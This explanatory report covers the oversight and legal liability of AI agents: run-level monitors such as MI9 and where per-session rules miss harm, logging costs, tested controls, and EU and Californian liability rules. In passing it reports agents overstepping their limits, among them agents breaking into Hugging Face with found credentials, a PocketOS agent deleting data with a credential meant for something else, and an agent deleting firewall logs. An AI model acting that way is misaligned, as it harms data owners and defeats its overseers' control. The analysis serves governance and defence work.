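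The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, sets out clear goals but no specific technical measures, according to Khoo and colleagues. The cyber agencies recommend another NIST document, on "zero trust" architecture, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside its own network. Under this approach, the payment tool should not trust the refund agent just because it belongs to the shop. But zero trust cannot detect a wrong decision by an agent that has proved its identity and stays within its permissions.

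### Judging a whole run

A check on a single action can miss harm that comes from a series of them. Suppose a company buys gifts for 600 employees, each as a separate $40 order. All the orders arrive late, so the company emails the shop a list of them. The shop's agent misreads the policy and refunds every order on the list, $24,000 in total. Each refund is for a real order by the customer who wrote the email, goes to the original payment method and is under the $50 limit, so every check passes.

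In the notation of the first section, a permission check tests whether the action aₜ is acceptable, while a run-level rule tests whether the whole sequence a₁, …, aₜ is acceptable. A rule that pauses any run after its third refund would have stopped the shop's mistake at $120. It would hardly ever delay a genuine customer, because one email to this shop normally leads to one refund.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people in the risk department of the bank Barclays, is an early and detailed proposal of this kind. It describes a layer of software that receives a record of every event in a run, such as a new goal, a memory lookup, a tool call or a message to another agent. The software checks the sequence of events against rules, reviews permissions when the agent's goal changes and looks for unusual behaviour. It can contain an agent in four graded steps instead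 of simply shutting it down.

The rules work as finite-state machines, programs that are always in one of a few defined states and move between them when certain events occur. The example rule for bank transfers starts in an idle state and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the rule moves to an accepting state. Otherwise it reports a violation.

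In this example, the harness must hold the payment until the approval arrives, or the money may have left before MI9 reports anything. The 60-second limit also encourages managers to approve without reading.

MI9 decides how closely to watch an agent by scoring its autonomy, its ability to adapt and its continuity, meaning how far it keeps information between sessions. Each of the three has four criteria worth 0 to 3 points, so its total lies between 0 and 12. The index is the average of the three totals, each divided by 12:

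ARI = (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12) / 3

Suppose the refund agent scores 6 for autonomy and 3 for adaptability. Without memory, it scores 0 for continuity, and its index is 0.25, in the lowest of four tiers. With a memory that scores 6, its index rises to 0.42, which moves it up a tier and brings more monitoring. This is one of the few proposals in which memory by itself leads to stricter oversight. But the three dimensions describe how the agent works, not how much damage it can do, so an agent that can refund $50 and one that can refund $50,000 could get the same score. IMDA's questions about severity and reversibility would fill that gap.

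MI9's rules have limits that matter for memory and for groups of agents. Each agent has its own copy of a rule, a pattern usually covers fewer than ten events, and the software deletes the copy when the session ends. If the shop's agent stores its mistake about late parcels as a note and 600 customers then write separately, each starts a new session containing one refund, so the rule that pauses a run after three refunds never applies. The shop would need a second rule that counts refunds by reason across all sessions.

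A broader rule would also stop more legitimate work. If the shop normally pays $9,000 a day in small refunds and caps the daily total at $12,000, the cap would limit the mistaken payments, but once reached it would also block refunds to honest customers for the rest of the day. Wang, Singhal and colleagues write that wrongly halting legitimate work is often worse than occasionally missing a violation. That may be true for reports and searches, but it is doubtful for payments, which the company may never get back.

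They also claim that events arriving too late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. Their example seems to contradict this. If the record of a manager's approval arrives after the deadline, the rule would presumably report a transfer that the manager had approved.

By 2026, official guidance included similar ideas. The six agencies recommend monitoring agents while they run, comparing an agent's current goals with the approved ones before it acts, and triggering alerts or pauses based on rules or departures from normal behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs what data an agent may read, from "action control", which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do at the moment it acts. It also calls for a record that links the original data to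 the final effect, with an entry for every handover between agents. Such a record could have shown the employee in the price-list example which quote depended on the false note.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident is the most prominent version in actual use.

### The cost of logging

Run-level controls depend on detailed records. The six agencies want operators to log prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning and decisions. They acknowledge that the logs become very large and that much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight.

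The logs would cost more to review than to store. If each of the shop's 400 daily runs produces 50,000 tokens, the logs grow by 20 million tokens a day, or about 15 million words. One person would need about 1,000 hours to read that much, so the shop would have to use software to review nearly all of it. That software might be another language model, which can also make mistakes, as METR found with the Hugging Face transcripts.

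A two-part log would be more practical. For every refund, the payment tool could write one line with the order, amount, reason, source of the decision and any approval. The system could store the full transcripts separately for a limited time, and staff could read a random sample along with any run that triggered a rule. The short log would be enough for staff to notice 600 refunds with the same reason, and they could then use the transcripts to find where the misreading began.

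The shop should also keep the logs where the agent cannot change them, as the agencies recommend. In one of their scenarios, an agent with broad permissions installs a security update and also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. A further drawback of complete logs is that they copy customers' personal data into another place that the shop has to protect.

### Which controls researchers have tested

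Researchers have tested several individual controls, though mostly in simulated environments. The table sets their results beside those for MI9 and a proposed framework.

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Database tasks by Kaya and colleagues | Stopped agents from dropping tables on most systems, but hardly reduced the loss of rows on four of eight |
| Human confirmation | ROGUE-AI replications | No harm, with a simulated user who never tires |
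| Rules inserted again after compaction | Chen's tests | Violations fell from 30% to 0% |
| Tool description checked at every call | One ROGUE-AI replication | Harm fell from 15 of 16 sessions to none |
| Claims checked between agents | Planted errors, by Xie and colleagues | 89% to 94% of results stayed clean, against 2% without a defence |
| Run-level rules (MI9) | 1,000 synthetic scenarios | High detection and few false alarms, according to its creators |
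| Lifecycle framework by Syed and colleagues | None | Not validated |

MI9's test is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a language model wrote the records of agent behaviour used in it. The test shows how well the rules recognise simulated violations, but not whether MI9 would stop a working agent in time or how staff would react to its alerts over several months.

The framework by Syed and colleagues covers six phases, from specifying an agent to monitoring it in use, and requires evidence at a decision point in each phase before work continues. They say nobody has validated it empirically. A whole framework is much harder to test than one control, because researchers would have to compare companies that follow it with similar companies that don't, and count rare incidents in both.

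The evidence behind official guidance has a similar gap. Khoo and colleagues support each risk in their draft register with a real example or an academic study, which shows that the risk exists but not that the matching control works. They expect significant risk to remain even with several controls in place. IMDA's account of Dayos comes closest to reporting results from daily use. The company replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but the case study does not report how often the agent made mistakes or how many of those mistakes the audits found.

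## Laws and liability that apply to agents

A company can ignore the Singapore framework or the cyber agencies' advice without breaking the law, but it may still have to pay for the damage its agent does. Whether it has to pay depends on who built the parts of the agent, what the victim lost, and when and where the company deployed the agent.

Suppose an online storage company in the EU builds an agent that frees up space by deleting the files of former customers. The agent runs on a model from a second company and deletes files through a tool from a third. The storage company starts using it in January 2027. In March a customer called Maria Keller closes her account, and the agent stores the note "Maria Keller has left". In October it retrieves the note and deletes the files of another Maria Keller, who is still a customer. She loses her family photos and the invoices from her work as a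 translator, and the storage company has no backup.

### What the AI Act requires of each company

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

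The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The storage company is both, because it built the agent and uses it. If it had bought a finished agent, the seller would be the provider and the storage company would be only the deployer. The model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the tool company has no role of its own unless the agent is high-risk.

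Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a finer division into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cautions that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the Act's fixed roles. An agent that can pick up new tools while it runs, for example, may have different suppliers from one week to the next.

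Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed these duties because technical standards and national certification arrangements were late. The law firm Cooley gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force.

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most bans on harmful practices |
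| 2 August 2026 | Transparency for AI that interacts with people or generates content |
| 2 December 2027 (before the change, 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 (before the change, 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk systems in products under EU safety law |

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the listed areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. File storage is not among them, so the storage company has few duties under the Act. It must support its staff's understanding of AI, and if its agent talks to customers, the customers must be able to tell that it is an AI. The European Commission (2026) named agents alongside chatbots when it presented guidelines on these transparency rules in July. But the agent deleted Keller's files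 without talking to anyone, so the transparency rules would not have helped her.

The model company has its own duties, whatever the storage company does with the model. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them. If the Commission classifies a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must also assess and manage the risks, including those from autonomous use. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide that classification. These duties don't make the model company responsible for checking how a particular customer's agent writes and uses its notes.

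### The same mistake in a high-risk system

Suppose the company uses its agent to rank job applicants. The agent confuses two people, wrongly records that one has withdrawn, and deletes her application. Employment is a listed area, so from 2 December 2027 the company would have the full duties of a provider and a deployer.

As deployer, the company must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them and keep the logs for at least six months. In the example, the agent acted on a seven-month-old note, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have the record of the deletion but might have lost the record of where the note came from.

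The company must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of the model and the tools, specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to meet its own duties. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies this covers and made breaches punishable by fines. A useful agreement would state, for instance, whether the deletion tool can undo a deletion. Suppliers that make tools other than general-purpose models publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt. Many agents use open-source connectors to reach other software, so some of their most consequential parts may come without such an agreement.

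A company can also become the provider of a system that somebody else built. Under Article 25 of the Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general office agent to screen applicants. The original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

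That exception is fair to a seller who never meant the agent for hiring, but it also lets a sentence in the seller's terms leave the employer with all the duties of a provider and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. An employer would choose another agent if it noticed that sentence, but otherwise it may not learn of the problem until something goes wrong.

The postponement also affects agents already in use. For systems on the market or in service before the new dates, the high-risk duties apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts using its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet those duties. The notes the agent stores in memory could change its behaviour a great deal in that time, but they would probably not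 count as a change of design.

The Act also does not compensate victims. The AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing parts of the Act, can inspect premises, order companies to keep data and impose fines for the systems it supervises. The fines go into the EU budget, so Keller or the rejected applicant has to seek compensation elsewhere.

### Claiming compensation for a defective agent

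Keller's best route is probably the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither directive, because the old directive of 1985 applied only to products from before 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this.

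Under the directive, software is a product, and a manufacturer is liable for damage that a defect in its product causes. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. She doesn't need to have bought the product. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the storage company can be liable even though it never sold the agent to anyone.

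If the storage company had bought the agent ready-made and left it unchanged, the seller would be the manufacturer, and Keller would have to claim against the seller or rely on her contract with the storage company. That could change if the storage company added persistent memory or a deletion tool without the seller's consent, because a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Giving a chat assistant a memory and permission to delete files could well meet both conditions.

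A component's maker is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. The table shows how this applies to the three companies.

| Company | Basis for Keller's claim | Its most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Storage company | It made the agent | The defect arose after launch, when the agent wrote the note |
| Model company | Its model is a component | The fault lies in how the storage company designed the agent's memory |
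| Tool company | Its deletion tool is a component | The tool deleted exactly the files the agent named |

The model and tool companies' defences may succeed, since a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the larger product. If more than one company is liable, Keller can claim her whole loss from any of them. For example, if recovering what she can of her photos costs €3,000, she can claim all of it from the storage company, which can then try to get a share back from the others. Keller does not have to wait for the outcome.

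### A defect that appears after launch

The storage company's answer is that a manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into service. The agent worked correctly in January, and the false note in its memory dates from March.

Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The storage company runs the agent on its own systems and can change it at any time. It would also be liable for a model update that made the agent trust its notes more readily, if it had authorised the update. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

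It is less clear whether a note is software. The company could argue that the note is data the agent recorded and that the software did not change. I expect Keller would do better to argue that the defect was there from the start, because the company had built an agent that could delete a customer's files based on an unchecked note containing only a name. The false note in March exposed that defect but did not create it. The directive's wording does not settle the question.

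The company's one other general defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Researchers and government agencies had already described false memory entries in 2026, so this would be hard to prove for an agent launched in 2027. Member states may remove this defence, in some cases only for particular kinds of product.

If an attacker had planted the note through a manipulated email, the storage company would still be fully liable to Keller for a defective agent, because a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. Keller's own fault can reduce it, for example if she had ignored repeated warnings that her files were about to be deleted. The company's terms of service can't exclude its liability to her.

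### Proving what the agent did

Keller cannot see the agent's memory, so she probably doesn't know about the note. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It makes the same presumption if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Deleting a current customer's files as if they were a former customer's seems to qualify. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it is excessively difficult and Keller shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

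The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, and the directive does not require the company to log what its agent stores or retrieves. A company with poor logs might have nothing to disclose. Courts could treat missing logs as a failure to disclose, but that isn't written in the directive. If they don't, a company that keeps careful records could face more evidence against it than a careless competitor would.

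### Losses outside the directive

Keller can claim for her photos but probably not for her invoices, because the directive covers the destruction of data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. The rule for physical property excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it would cover a laptop that she uses for both work and private life. The directive apparently would not cover the destruction of a file that she uses for both.

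Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. The PocketOS deletion would therefore fall outside it even if it had happened in the EU after December 2026, since the victims were businesses and the lost bookings were professional data. The same is true of the deletion of SaaStr's database. Businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national law, and a cloud provider's standard terms may limit what they can recover. The directive mainly benefits private people, but several of the best-documented deletions by agents have hit companies.

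Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also excluded. This exclusion might cover an agent such as OpenClaw, depending on how its developers supply it, but a company that builds a commercial product on such software can still be liable as that product's manufacturer.

Keller may have a separate claim under data protection law, since her files contain personal data and both the AI Act and the directive leave that law in place.

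### California's ban on blaming the AI

If the same thing happened in California, the storage company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had caused the harm on its own. The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) denies that defense to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. The governor approved the law on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

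AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation, so Keller would still need a legal basis for her claim, such as negligence. The California Senate (2025) summarises the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property. Keller could argue that a careful company would have matched the account number as well as the name, or kept deleted files for 30 days. Published guidance could serve as evidence of what a careful company does.

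The law expressly leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The storage company may not argue that the agent made the decision by itself, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent confusing two customers. The arguments are similar, and a skilled lawyer may present much of the first as the second. The difference matters most when an agent behaves in a way that nobody has seen before. In Keller's case the foreseeability argument is weak, because customers often share names and a program that deletes files needs a way to tell customers apart.

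The model company developed the AI, so the ban applies to it as well. The ban may not apply to the tool company if it made only an ordinary deletion program. Each company can still try to shift part of the blame to the others, so the law does not decide how they should divide the loss.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement by the bill's author, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail". Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted, which fits the text better. Because of the ban, a court doesn't have to decide whether an agent is autonomous enough to take the blame. Without it, companies would have had the best excuse when their agents were most autonomous, and so a reason to supervise them less.

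### Treating the agent like an employee

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others. An employer, for example, is usually responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Applied to AI, this rule would make the storage company liable because deleting old files was the agent's job. Keller would not have to find a defect in the agent's design.

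The main objection is that this rule normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and software has no duty of care to breach. Courts could get around this by asking whether the deletion would have been careless if a person had done it. That test would work in Keller's case, since an employee who deleted a customer's files after checking only her name would clearly have been careless.

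The rule that employers are liable only for acts within the scope of an employee's work is harder to apply to agents. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and it used a credential meant for something else. If an employee had done this, the employer could argue that it was outside the scope of the job. If courts accepted the same argument for software, victims would have the weakest claims when an agent strayed furthest from its task. AB 316 was meant to remove roughly this defense.

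### Liability without fault

Another approach is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agent does, no matter how careful the company was. The law has long applied this rule to some dangerous activities, such as blasting. Part of the argument for it is that a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose the storage agent deletes the wrong customer's files once in 10,000 cleanups, costing the customer €5,000. The expected harm is €0.50 per cleanup. A check that costs €0.10 and prevents nine in ten of these mistakes would prevent €0.45 of that harm.

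A company that pays for every mistake would add the check. Under a negligence rule, if customers proved carelessness in only one case in ten, the company would expect to pay €0.05 per cleanup. That is less than the cost of the check, so leaving it out would save money.

The objection is that a company would face stricter liability for an agent than for a person doing the same work. It might keep employees who make more mistakes than the agent, because it would not have to pay for mistakes they made despite taking reasonable care. Strict liability for the company using the agent also gives the model developer little direct reason to improve its model, unless their contract shifts some of the cost to the developer. A small storage company is unlikely to get such a term from a large developer.

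The Product Liability Directive is a compromise between the two rules. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful, but the victim must show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has several defences.

### Duties to log and identify agents

These rules do little for victims who cannot find out whose agent harmed them. A third proposal would therefore require companies to log what their agents do and attach an identifier to each agent's requests, so that the owner of a website or database could trace them to the company responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face knew within days that an autonomous system was involved but not who was running it.

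The incident also shows the weakness of identifiers. Those agents used credentials they had found or obtained through security flaws, and an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to present its own identifier. Requiring identifiers would work better for ordinary mistakes by agents with official access, such as the one that deleted Keller's files, but the victims of those mistakes usually know which company to contact.

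Logs help with a different problem, finding out why the agent acted as it did. If an agent has persistent memory, the company would have to keep the log for as long as the notes it explains, rather than for a fixed six months. The company would then be storing more personal data for longer, including data about former customers who expect it to be deleted. It could limit this conflict by recording only each note's source, date and account number. Those details would have been enough to show that the note about Maria Keller belonged to somebody else.
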